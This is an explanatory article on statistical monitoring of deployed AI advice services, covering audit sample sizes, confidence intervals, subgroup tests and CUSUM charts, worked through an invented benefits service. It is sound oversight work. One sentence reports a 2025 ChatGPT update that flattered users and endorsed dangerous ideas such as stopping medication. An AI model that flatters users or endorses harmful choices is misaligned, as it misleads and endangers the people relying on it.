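# Detecting Rising Error Rates in Deployed AI Advisory Systems with User Reports and Expert Audits

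## Errors, user reports and expert audits

An AI advisory system is a computer program that gives people answers or recommendations that they act on. Today it is usually built on a large language model. Hospitals use such systems to support clinical decisions, companies to help customers, and governments to explain taxes and benefits. Britain's GOV.UK Chat, for example, answers questions from the guidance on the government's website. In two public pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Every such system gets some answers wrong, and the share of wrong answers can rise after launch. Operators can detect the rise mainly through user reports and expert audits. User reports arrive quickly and in large numbers but give a skewed picture. Audits, in which experts check a small sample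 of answers, are slower and more expensive but more trustworthy.

Users often cannot tell from an answer's wording that it is wrong. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that explains tax to people on low incomes, put common tax questions to GOV.UK Chat. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot said no capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. British tax law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so there may be tax to pay. The giver might learn of the mistake from the tax office a year or more later, and a person wrongly told that they have no claim to a benefit may never learn of it. Users have usually acted by then. Participants in the GOV.UK pilots told researchers that the answers helped them decide what to do next.

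The operator is not much better able to identify errors. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, note that the correct labels needed to check a deployed clinical model are often late, expensive or unavailable. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, list the same difficulty for AI systems in general.

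### The basic terms

The error rate is the share of all answers in a period that a competent expert would judge wrong under a written standard. If a benefits chatbot gives 100 answers on Monday and an experienced adviser would mark seven of them wrong, Monday's error rate is 7%. A more lenient standard would produce a lower error rate from the same answers. The Government Digital Service puts GOV.UK Chat's accuracy at 90%, up from 76% at its earliest benchmark, but its assessors pass an answer only if it meets every standard for published content, and many of the failures answer part of the question correctly. The way cases are counted can also lower the rate. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, divides the confirmed bad answers by all the cases in a fixed set, including those on which the review reached no verdict, so the result is better read as a minimum.

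Severity is the harm that a wrong answer can do if the user acts on it. A wrong opening time costs someone a bus fare, while the wrong answer about the house could cost thousands of pounds. The error rate counts both equally, so an operator may want a separate rate for severe errors.

A user report is any signal from a user that an answer was bad. For example, a customer might click thumbs-down because the chatbot named a form that does not exist, or a doctor might override a dosage suggestion and type in a reason. The report rate is the share of all answers that draw such a report, and it is usually small. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found that Google developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of some 36,000 turns with a coding assistant. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's staff assistant handled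 about 2,000 queries a week and collected 495 thumbs-down ratings in three months, which is roughly 2% of queries.

Users choose whether to report, and those who do are moved by dissatisfaction, which only partly overlaps with error. As Nam and colleagues point out, a user may be content with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one. Other reports have nothing to do with correctness. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) analysed 107 feedback entries on a clinical note-taking agent and found that 22 concerned matters such as a recording that the clinician could not stop while it was paused. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, concludes that rates among rated conversations do not carry over to all traffic, though changes in those rates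 over time are still informative. Even these changes mislead if users' reporting habits shift, for instance because a redesign makes the feedback button easier to find.

User reports still carry information that is hard to get elsewhere. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, four versions of each, and had two models revise them with and without a simulated user's comment. The smaller model repaired 43% of the errors without the comment and 78% with it; the larger model repaired 86% and 96%. The researchers then showed an LLM judge, a language model that marks answers in place of an expert, both revisions from the 205 cases that the larger model had repaired only with the comment. The judge preferred the repaired version only 55% of the time. The experiment somewhat overstates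 how much users help, since the model that wrote the comments had also planted the errors and knew where they were. In real conversations, an automatic filter classed only 48% of critical comments as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. The others reflected personal wishes, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan.

In an expert audit, qualified reviewers check a chosen sample of real answers. For example, a tax adviser might draw 50 of yesterday's answers at random and mark each against the written standard. In the first GOV.UK pilot, the team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, out of 23,838 questions. Other operators check a much smaller share. The Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum cases for its staff, and *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that Home Office experts checked just 0.3%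 of the summaries between April and July. Samples are small partly because audits take a lot of expert time. In the project that Shah and colleagues describe, twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on preparation alone, writing and validating marking criteria for 823 cases.

To detect a rise, the operator also needs a baseline, which is the error rate in a period it considers normal. Open Rights Group found that the Home Office's spot checks had higher error rates than its pilot. The pilot serves as the baseline here, but the comparison is fair only if both used a similar mix of cases and the same marking standard.

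A false alarm is an alarm raised when the error rate has not risen, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm. Power is the probability that a test raises an alarm when the error rate has risen by a stated amount. A smoke alarm may detect nine in ten burning pans but only two in ten smouldering cigarettes, and power likewise depends on the size of the rise, so a figure for power means little without it. Detection delay is the time, or the number of audited answers, between the start of a rise and the alarm. A more sensitive setting raises power and shortens the delay, but it also causes more false alarms.

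### An invented service

A hypothetical benefits-advice service gives 50,000 answers a week. At its baseline error rate of 4%, 2,000 of them are wrong. Users send 500 reports a week, 300 about wrong answers and 200 about right ones. The operator can pay for 200 expert audits a week.

| Answers in one week | Reported | Not reported | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Right | 200 | 47,800 | 48,000 |
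| All | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |

Users report 1% of answers, a rate between the figures from Google and NVIDIA. Of the reported answers, 60% are wrong, so a report is a strong hint of an error. But 85% of wrong answers, or 1,700 a week, go unreported and are mixed in with 47,800 unreported right answers.

The operator knows for certain only the table's bottom row, which shows that 500 of the 50,000 answers drew a report and 49,500 did not. Finding out that 300 of the reports are justified would take 500 expert reviews, and the budget covers 200. If 1,000 more answers a week were wrong but plausible enough that nobody reported them, the error rate would rise from 4% to 6% and the number of reports would not change.

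### Estimating, detecting and diagnosing

"Monitoring accuracy" may mean any of three tasks. The first is estimating the error rate, such as the share of last week's answers that were wrong, with a margin of uncertainty. The second is detecting a rise, which means deciding whether the rate is now above the baseline while limiting how often that decision is a false alarm. The third is diagnosing the cause so that someone can fix it.

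The invented service's 200 weekly audits show how estimating the error rate, detecting a rise and diagnosing its cause differ. If the experts draw their 200 answers at random from all 50,000, they will find about eight wrong ones in an average week, which gives an estimate of 4%. Suppose they find eleven the next week. The estimate is now 5.5%, but the count often varies by three through chance alone, so the operator has a new estimate but has not yet detected a rise. If the eleven wrong answers are on eleven different subjects, an engineer will not learn much about the cause from them either. If the experts instead use all 200 audits on reported answers, they will find around 120 errors, which is plenty to sort into patterns, but they will learn nothing about the 1,700 errors that no user reported.

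Some published programmes state which task they have chosen. *MATRI* (2026), which describes an assistant for maternal health, reports that conversations were reviewed every week to find recurring failures, not to estimate an overall accuracy rate. Reviewers first filtered and de-duplicated the conversations, which is sensible when looking for faults but would distort an estimate, because a fault that occurred in a hundred near-identical conversations might appear only once. Dolin and colleagues, who write about predictive clinical models and not language models, set up separate statistical tests for whether the incoming data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount. Finding the patients affected by the decline is a further step. In a hospital example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, senior clinicians follow a similar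 order. They look at signals such as clusters of overrides and incident reports, separate random variation from drift, and only then consider the cause.

Diagnosing reported errors tends to be the laborious part. One NVIDIA employee asked how many vacation days the company gives in Canada and was told there was not enough information. The system had sent the question to the component that holds public-holiday calendars instead of the one for company policies. A user can see that such an answer is useless, but not why. Shukla and colleagues traced 26 of the 495 thumbs-down ratings to such misrouting. They also read 250 of the ratings by hand, found ten questions that the system had rephrased wrongly, and judged this kind of review unworkable at scale. They classed more than 90% of the 495 ratings as "other errors".

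### Why an error rate rises

The most direct cause of a rising error rate is a change to the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began to complain that it flattered them and endorsed dangerous ideas, such as stopping their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*). The operator can also cause errors without changing the model, by editing a setting or the prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every question). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes one decline in quality to a changed default, a caching bug and a prompt edit. Another cause is a serving fault, which is a defect in the hardware or software that runs the model, such as a server that cuts off the end of long questions. A serving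 fault can be hard to reproduce because it may affect only some users.

Error rates can also rise for reasons outside the software. Many advisory systems compose their answers from documents they look up. GOV.UK Chat works this way, and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes filters that favour up-to-date pages, because the model needs the right information to answer accurately. If a benefit rate changes in April but the page still shows the old one, an answer that was right in March becomes wrong even though the system behaves as before.

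A change in the kinds of questions people ask has a similar effect. Suppose the invented service gets 2% of simple questions and 12% of hard ones wrong, and one question in five is hard. Its error rate is then 4%. If a reform doubles the share of hard questions to two in five, the rate rises to 6%, even though the service answers each kind as well as before. Because the mix of live questions shifts in this way, *CARE* uses its live rate of bad answers only for monitoring and compares versions of the system on a fixed set of cases. An operator should also check for changes in how errors are judged, since new reviewers or a stricter standard can raise the measured rate while the answers stay the same.

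### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Statistical theory can be used to calculate exactly how many audits an operator needs to catch a given rise in errors, but its assumptions can fail when reviewers make mistakes or samples are not random. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true error rate and can check whether a method catches the rise and how late, though only in the situations the researcher thought to build. Controlled experiments are the best evidence on whether people notice wrong advice, although volunteers on a set task may behave differently from claimants with money at stake. Case reports provide real causes and delays, but they cover only declines that somebody noticed and chose to publish, so they cannot show how many went unnoticed. Records of practice, such as surveys, audit programmes and official rules, document what operators check and what it costs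 them, but seldom whether the checking would have caught a rise.

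## How many expert reviews it takes to see a rise

An audit of 200 randomly chosen answers works like 200 tosses of a biased coin. Each answer has the same chance p of being wrong, and one draw does not affect the next, so the number of errors k in n reviews follows the binomial distribution:

P(k errors) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n. At the invented service's baseline of 4%, the experts find exactly eight errors in only 14% of weeks. They find between six and ten in 63% of weeks, and eleven or more in 18%, or roughly one week in six. (The calculation assumes that the experts mark every answer correctly, which real reviewers do not.)

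### Reading a single audit

The usual measure of uncertainty in an audit's estimate is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated audits. Eight errors in 200 reviews give an estimate of 4%, with a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96 / 200), or about 1.4 percentage points. The textbook interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 1.3% to 6.7%.

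The textbook 95% confidence interval is unreliable when errors are rare. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates that if 0.5% of a production line's items are defective, the interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591 items, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because about 15% of samples contain exactly one defect, and the interval's upper limit for those samples is just above 0.5% at 591 items but just below it at 592. The problem is milder at more ordinary rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of language models with 100 questions each and found that the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

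Both papers recommend the Wilson interval, among others. It contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from p instead of from the observed rate. For eight errors in 200, it runs from 2.0% to 7.7%. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, runs from 1.7% to 7.7%. For the invented service, the Wilson limits correspond to about 1,000 and 3,850 wrong answers a week.

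When an audit finds no errors, the textbook interval shrinks to zero width, as if the service were perfect. A better upper limit is the highest error rate that would leave a 5% chance of finding no errors. If the rate is p, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 200 reviews with no errors, the upper 95% limit is 1.5%, which would mean 750 wrong answers a week.

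In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. Drug-safety staff also use it, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of their methods, notes that it applies equally to subgroups such as an age band. A clean audit of 200 answers might include only 20 about housing benefit, and the exact upper limit on the error rate for that topic would then be 14%.

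### The sample size for a known baseline

Suppose the operator knows the baseline error rate p₀ exactly and wants to detect a rise to p₁. It raises an alarm if the share of errors in the audit is above a threshold, and it must choose both the threshold and the number of reviews.

To limit false alarms to 5%, the line has to sit 1.645 standard errors above the baseline, because a normal distribution exceeds that point 5% of the time. Call this multiplier a. The standard error at the baseline is √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), so the line is at

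p₀ + a√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

If the error rate has risen to p₁, audit results scatter around p₁ instead. For 80% of them to land above the line, the line has to sit 0.842 standard errors below p₁. Call this second multiplier b. The line is then also at

p₁ − b√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n)

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

n = [ (a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

This one-sided formula comes from *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. For a rise from 4% to 8%, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.196 + 0.842 × 0.271, or 0.551. Dividing that by the rise of 0.04 and squaring the result gives 190 reviews. The alarm threshold is 6.3%, or twelve errors, so the thirteenth error would trigger the alarm.

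The formula treats the number of errors as if it could take any value, but an audit cannot find 12.4 errors, which matters in small samples. With 200 reviews, an alarm at thirteen errors has a false-alarm rate of 6.0%, over the limit. An alarm at fourteen lowers that rate to 3.1% but also lowers power to 74%. Exact binomial probabilities show that the smallest audit to meet both targets has 211 reviews, with an alarm at fourteen errors. NIST's handbook suggests correcting for whole numbers by adding 1/(p₁ − p₀) to the formula's sample size, which gives 215 here, close to the exact answer.

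| Rise in error rate | Reviews by formula | Reviews by exact calculation | Errors that trigger the alarm | Weeks at 200 audits a week | Extra wrong answers in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 8% | 190 | 211 | 14 | 1.1 | 2,100 |
| 4% to 6% | 682 | 715 | 38 | 3.6 | 3,600 |
| 4% to 5% | 2,558 | 2,640 | 123 | 13.2 | 6,600 |

Each halving of the rise multiplies the number of reviews by nearly four. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample, so an operator who wants to see a gap half as wide needs a standard error half as large, and that takes four times the reviews. (The multiple is slightly under four because a smaller p₁ also means slightly less scatter.)

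The last column counts the wrong answers above the usual 2,000 a week that users receive while the experts work through the sample, assuming the rise begins when the sample does. A rise to 5% adds only 500 wrong answers a week, a quarter as many as a rise to 8%, but it takes over twelve times as long to confirm. Users therefore receive about three times as many extra wrong answers before an operator can be reasonably sure of the smaller rise.

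Stricter targets require more reviews. For the rise from 4% to 6%, increasing power from 80% to 90% raises the formula's result from 682 to about 980 reviews. Keeping power at 80% but allowing only 1% false alarms raises it to about 1,075. These figures are for one test on one completed sample, and an operator who repeats the test every week will accumulate false alarms over time.

Even a fairly large sample can leave it unclear whether an error rate has risen. In an example from NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, a chip factory whose defect rate used to be at most 10% tests 200 wafers from a new process and finds 26 defective, or 13%. That is 1.41 standard errors above 10%, short of the 1.645 needed to conclude that the new process is worse, although it may well be.

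### The number of reviews matters, not the share

The sample-size formula contains no term for the service's total traffic. If the answers are chosen at random, 200 reviews can be enough even when they cover only 0.4% of 50,000 answers, just as one spoonful is enough to judge the salt in a well-stirred pot of any size.

Traffic has a small effect on the margin of error through a correction that multiplies the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of answers given and n is the number reviewed. With 200 reviews and a 4% error rate, the textbook margin is ±2.66 points for a service that gives 5,000 answers a week and ±2.72 points for one that gives five million. The two estimates are about equally precise, even though the smaller service has reviewed 4% of its answers and the larger one 0.004%.

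So a figure such as the Home Office's 0.3% of asylum summaries is hard to judge without the total number of summaries. Reviewing 0.3% of a million summaries would mean 3,000 reviews, enough to detect a rise from 4% to 5%, but 0.3% of 1,000 would be only three. A rule to "check 1% of answers" has the same problem. It would give the invented service 500 reviews a week, but a service with 2,000 weekly answers would get only 20, in which experts would find less than one error on average at the 4% baseline.

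### When the baseline is itself an estimate

The figures so far treat the 4% baseline as known. A baseline estimated from an earlier audit has its own error, which can easily cause false alarms. Suppose the operator estimated 4% from a single audit that found eight errors in 200, but the true baseline was 5.5%, which is well inside the Wilson interval. An alarm set at fourteen errors would then go off in 21% of ordinary weeks instead of 3%.

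The remedy is to compare two samples, one from the baseline period and one from the current period. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing whether AI agents have got worse after a change, gives the number needed in each:

n = (a + b)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Detecting a rise from 4% to 8% this way takes 433 reviews in each period, or 435 with a common variant that pools the two samples to calculate the standard error. The total is about 870, more than four times the 190 needed with a known baseline. The difference between two estimates includes the sampling error of both, which roughly doubles the sample needed, and the operator has to collect that sample twice. A rise from 4% to 6% takes about 1,470 reviews in each period. A rise from 4% to 5% takes about 5,300, which is half a year of the invented service's audits before the change and another half year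 after it.

The operator can avoid most of this extra work by building up its baseline in advance. After ten weeks without a rise in the error rate, it has 2,000 baseline reviews and needs only a little over 200 new ones to detect a rise to 8%. If the rise begins during those weeks, the baseline includes part of it, and the rest is harder to detect.

Published sample sizes are worth recalculating. Bhardwaj quotes 109 trials for detecting a fall in an agent's success rate from 90% to 80% with 90% power, but the formula cited for that figure gives 190. NIST's example, with the same power and equivalent rates (defects rising from 10% to 20%), needs only 102 trials, or 112 with the continuity correction, because it assumes a known baseline and a one-sided test.

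### The smallest rise an audit can detect

An operator with a fixed budget knows how many reviews it can run and has to calculate how small a rise they can detect. The smallest difference that a test has a good chance of detecting, usually 80%, is called the minimum detectable effect. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends calculating it before running any comparison of AI systems. For one week of 200 reviews at the invented service, it is about 4 percentage points, or slightly more by exact calculation. Pooling four weeks of reviews lowers it to 1.8 points, and pooling thirteen weeks lowers it to 1 point.

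The operator will usually miss smaller rises in a single weekly audit. With the alarm set at fourteen errors, one week's audit has a 32% chance of catching a rise to 6% and a 13% chance of catching a rise to 5%. A week without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the error rate has not risen. Bhardwaj's framework allows for this by adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail.

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of language models' long-term memory, shows how to report such a result. Its pilot of 172 paired comparisons found a difference of 0.009 on the study's scale, but the smallest difference it could reliably detect was about 0.033. Detecting an effect of the observed size would take 10 to 15 times as many comparisons because, as in the audits, the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect size. The paper therefore treats its null result as compatible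 with either no effect or one too small for the pilot to detect.

When a weak test does raise an alarm, the rise looks larger than it is. If the invented service's true error rate has risen to 5%, the weekly alarm goes off only when the experts happen to find at least fourteen errors, or 7%. The operator will then believe that the rate has risen by three points or more, when it has risen by one. Jarmak describes a similar case with a coding benchmark, where one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run but by only 0.0035 after three runs of each.

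Jarmak also advises choosing the target rise before seeing any results, based on how large a rise would change a decision. For a benefits service, that might be the rise at which the operator would withdraw an update or put a warning on the page. Calculating power afterwards from the observed rise is circular, because a small observed rise will always appear to have had low power.

Every such plan also depends on a guess about the baseline error rate. To detect a rise of two percentage points, the invented service needs about 390 reviews if its baseline is 2%, and about 1,220 if its baseline is 8%. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in testing whether a compressed model is as accurate as the original, where the number of test items needed depends on how often the two models disagree. One published claim rested on 1,838 items. Across the middle half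 of the disagreement rates that the study considered, the number needed ranged from 1,364 to 4,328, so the test could have been large enough or less than half the necessary size, depending on the rate assumed.

### Asking both versions the same questions

An operator that suspects a particular update has raised the error rate can put the same questions to the old and new versions and compare the marks question by question. This works much better than comparing one week's answers with another's. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to check whether changes that make a model cheaper to run have also made it less accurate.

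Only the questions on which the versions' marks differ help show which version is better. If neither is better, those questions should split about evenly between new errors and repaired ones. The test checks whether there are more new errors than chance would explain. It is more precise because it removes the variation between easy and hard questions, which affects both versions alike.

Suppose an update to the invented service turns right answers wrong on 3% of questions and wrong answers right on 1%. The error rate rises from 4% to 6%, and the marks before and after the update differ on 4% of questions. By Kübler and colleagues' formula, the number of questions needed is (a + b)² × 0.04 / 0.02², or about 620. Two separate random samples would need about 1,470 answers each. In one of their own tests, on a small Llama model, the researchers could clearly distinguish a 0.79-point fall in accuracy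 across several benchmarks from chance.

Pairing requires that the operator still has the old version, or at least its answers to a fixed set of questions. It also cannot detect a rise caused by people asking different questions, such as the shift towards hard ones after a benefits reform. A random audit of live answers has neither limitation.

### Several answers from one user

The binomial calculation assumes that errors in the reviewed answers are independent. This assumption fails if the sample contains several answers from the same conversation, user or topic, because they tend to be right or wrong together. For example, a claimant whose circumstances the system handles badly may get five bad answers in a row.

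Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering multiplies the number of reviews needed:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of reviewed answers per cluster, and ρ measures how alike the answers within a cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the answers in each cluster are always all right or all wrong. Suppose the experts review 200 answers, five from each of 40 users, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8. The 200 reviews give as much information as 111 independent ones, and detecting a rise from 4% to 8% takes about 380 reviews instead of 211.

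One experiment in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses 2,268 comparisons between a language model and human annotators, but these come from only 81 clinical notes, each checked for 28 kinds of information. If a confusing note leads to mistakes in several categories, the comparisons provide less information than 2,268 independent ones would. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes standard errors corrected for this clustering and a sample-size calculator. Such corrections can fail in small samples, however. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual adjustment for clustered questions still gave intervals that contained the true value too rarely.

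An operator can avoid most of this difficulty by sampling individual answers at random from the whole week's log. With 50,000 answers in the log, few of the 200 sampled will come from the same user, and the binomial interval for that week's error rate holds even if errors cluster. Reading whole conversations gives the experts more context and may save them time, but an operator who samples this way should count conversations rather than answers when planning the sample, or apply the design effect.

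### A rise in one subgroup

Many faults affect only some users. If a subgroup receives a share s of all answers and its error rate rises by d points, the overall rate rises by only s × d. Suppose one in ten of the invented service's answers is about housing benefit, and an outdated page pushes the error rate for those answers from 4% to 14%. Someone asking about housing benefit is now more than three times as likely to get a wrong answer, but the overall rate rises only from 4% to 5%, and the random audit needs 2,640 reviews, or thirteen weeks, to detect the rise.

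Auditing housing benefit separately reveals the rise much sooner. By exact calculation, detecting a rise from 4% to 14% takes only 47 reviews, with an alarm at five errors. The weekly random audit includes about 20 housing answers, so the operator would have 47 in two and a half weeks without extra reviews. If it directed all its audits to housing benefit, it would have them in a couple of days, but it would first have to know to check housing benefit.

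If it does not know, it can test every subject, but this produces more false alarms. With ten subjects and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the ten tests, allowing each 0.5%. Each subject then needs 80 reviews instead of 47, with an alarm at nine errors. At 20 reviews per subject a week, that takes four weeks, still far less than thirteen. The subjects have to be fixed in advance, because an analyst who searches through past errors for a cluster will nearly always find one.

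Real services vary this much between subjects. In the experiment with clinical notes, the language model agreed with the human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% between categories. A hospital that relied on the category with 58% agreement would get much less reliable results than the overall figure suggests.

### Rare but severe errors

Random audits are poorly suited to finding severe errors, which are the ones an operator most wants to catch. If one answer in 1,000 at the invented service could cost a claimant thousands of pounds, the service would give 50 such answers a week, but a random sample of 200 would contain none of them in 82% of weeks. By the rule of three, the operator would need 3,000 reviews that found no such error, or fifteen weeks' work, to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000.

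Detecting a change in the rate of severe errors is harder still. If the rate doubled to two in 1,000, the operator would need about 8,000 reviews by the sample-size formula, or about 9,060 by the exact calculation. At 200 reviews a week, 9,060 would take 45 weeks, during which users would receive about 2,300 more severe errors than usual. The doubling would raise the overall error rate only from 4% to 4.1%. Hiring more reviewers does not solve the problem at any realistic budget, because even 1,000 reviews a week would take nine weeks. To find severe errors sooner, the operator has to direct its reviews to answers where they are more likely, such as those users have reported or those involving large sums of money.

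## Testing every week without constant false alarms

Suppose the invented service tests its 200 audits every week, with a 5% false-alarm limit each time. If the error rate stays at 4% all year, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 tests is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the operator should expect two or three. An alarm set at fourteen errors has a weekly false-alarm rate of only 3.1%, but the chance of at least one false alarm over the year is still 81%. Engineers who have chased several false alarms are likely to take the next alarm less seriously.

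Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams of up to 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes and calculated a textbook lower limit for the true rate, which should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong that often when they calculated it once per stream, but when they recalculated it as outcomes arrived, the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

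As when testing ten subjects at once, the operator can divide the 5% allowance for false alarms among the year's 52 tests, which gives each just under 0.1%. An alarm then requires nineteen errors in 200 reviews. One week's audit catches a rise to 8% only 25% of the time, so detection takes four weeks on average. Each test also ignores errors from earlier weeks. Eighteen errors in each of two consecutive weeks would raise no alarm, although a service with a 4% error rate would almost never produce that result. The operator also has to decide the number of tests in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried a version with no end date, giving half the allowance to the first test, a quarter to the second and so on, and found that the limits did not tighten as data accumulated.

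A sequential test keeps its stated limit on false alarms even if the operator checks it after every new observation. Each method below either is a sequential test or gives a weaker guarantee about how often false alarms will occur.

### Control charts

Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in manufacturing a century ago. The version for proportions, the p chart, plots the error rate of each week's sample against limits three standard errors above and below the baseline. For 200 reviews a week and a baseline of 4%, the upper limit is 4% + 3 × 1.39%, or 8.2%, so the alarm goes off at seventeen errors. The lower limit falls below zero, so even a week with no errors can't signal an improvement.

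A normally distributed value is more than three standard errors above its mean only 0.13% of the time. Error counts are skewed when errors are rare, so the exact binomial chance of seventeen or more errors is higher, at 0.30%. That still means only one false alarm about every 330 weeks, or six years, on average. A threshold this high also slows detection. A rise to 8% triggers an alarm in 43% of weeks and takes an average of 2.3 weeks to detect, while a rise to 6% triggers one in only 9% of weeks and takes nearly eleven.

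The delay has two causes. Staff read the chart only at the end of each period, as Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons' results. The chart also treats each week separately, so several bad weeks in a row count for no more than one.

### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence from one audit to the next. The operator chooses a baseline and the rise it most wants to catch, here 4% and 8%. Each audited answer then gets a score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at 8% than at 4%:

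wrong answer: ln(0.08 / 0.04) = +0.693

right answer: ln(0.92 / 0.96) = −0.043

The operator keeps a running total of the scores, resets it to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

If the total is at zero and the next answer is right, the total stays at zero. A wrong answer then raises it to 0.693, ten right ones bring it down to 0.268, and another wrong one raises it to 0.961. About sixteen right answers cancel one wrong answer. With a threshold of 4, it takes at least six wrong answers to set off the alarm, and more if enough right ones come in between.

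The average change per audit depends on the error rate:

at 4%: 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.043 = −0.013

at 8%: 0.08 × 0.693 − 0.92 × 0.043 = +0.016

(Both results use unrounded scores.) Before a rise, the total tends to sink and the reset keeps it near zero. After a rise to 8%, it climbs. Dividing the threshold by the climb gives a first estimate of the detection delay, 4 / 0.0163, or 245 audits. This is too long, because the reset erases the effect of any lucky run of right answers just after the rise. A closer approximation is

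average delay = (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) / 0.0163

where h is the threshold plus about 0.23, since the last wrong answer usually carries the total somewhat past the line. For a threshold of 4, the result is 200 audits, or one week.

The average number of audits before a false alarm is called the average run length. The matching approximation is

average run length = (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.0131

which gives about 4,800 audits, or 24 weeks. The exponential appears because the total can reach the threshold without a rise only if the results happen to look far more like an 8% error rate than a 4% one, and each extra point on the threshold makes such a coincidence nearly three times rarer.

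| Threshold | Audits between false alarms | The same in weeks | Audits to detect a rise to 8% | Extra wrong answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,600 | 8 | 140 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 4,800 | 24 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 13,800 | 69 | 260 | 2,600 |
| 6 | 38,000 | 190 | 320 | 3,200 |

A CUSUM with a threshold of 4 is only slightly better than the weekly 5% test, which has a false alarm every 20 weeks on average. Raising the threshold from 4 to 6 makes false alarms about eight times rarer and adds only 120 audits to the delay. The best setting depends on how harmful false alarms and missed weeks are. At a threshold of 6.5, the CUSUM has false alarms about as rarely as the p chart, but it detects a rise to 8% in 1.8 weeks instead of 2.3, and a rise to 6% in about six weeks instead of nearly eleven.

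The time to a false alarm varies widely, so an average run length is not a guaranteed period without one. With an average of 24 weeks, half of the false alarms come within about 17 weeks, and the chance of at least one in a year is 88%. To keep that chance below 5%, the operator would have to set a threshold of about 7.7. Detecting a rise in the error rate to 8% would then take about 425 audits, which is still half as many as with the divided weekly test.

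The figures also depend on an accurate baseline. If the true rate in normal times is 5% rather than 4%, a threshold of 4 produces a false alarm about every 1,200 audits, or six weeks. The operator also usually can't set the run length to an exact value, because the total moves in jumps. In simulations of the method, *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) used the threshold with the shortest average run length above 500 observations, because exactly 500 was generally not possible.

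### CUSUM charts in hospitals

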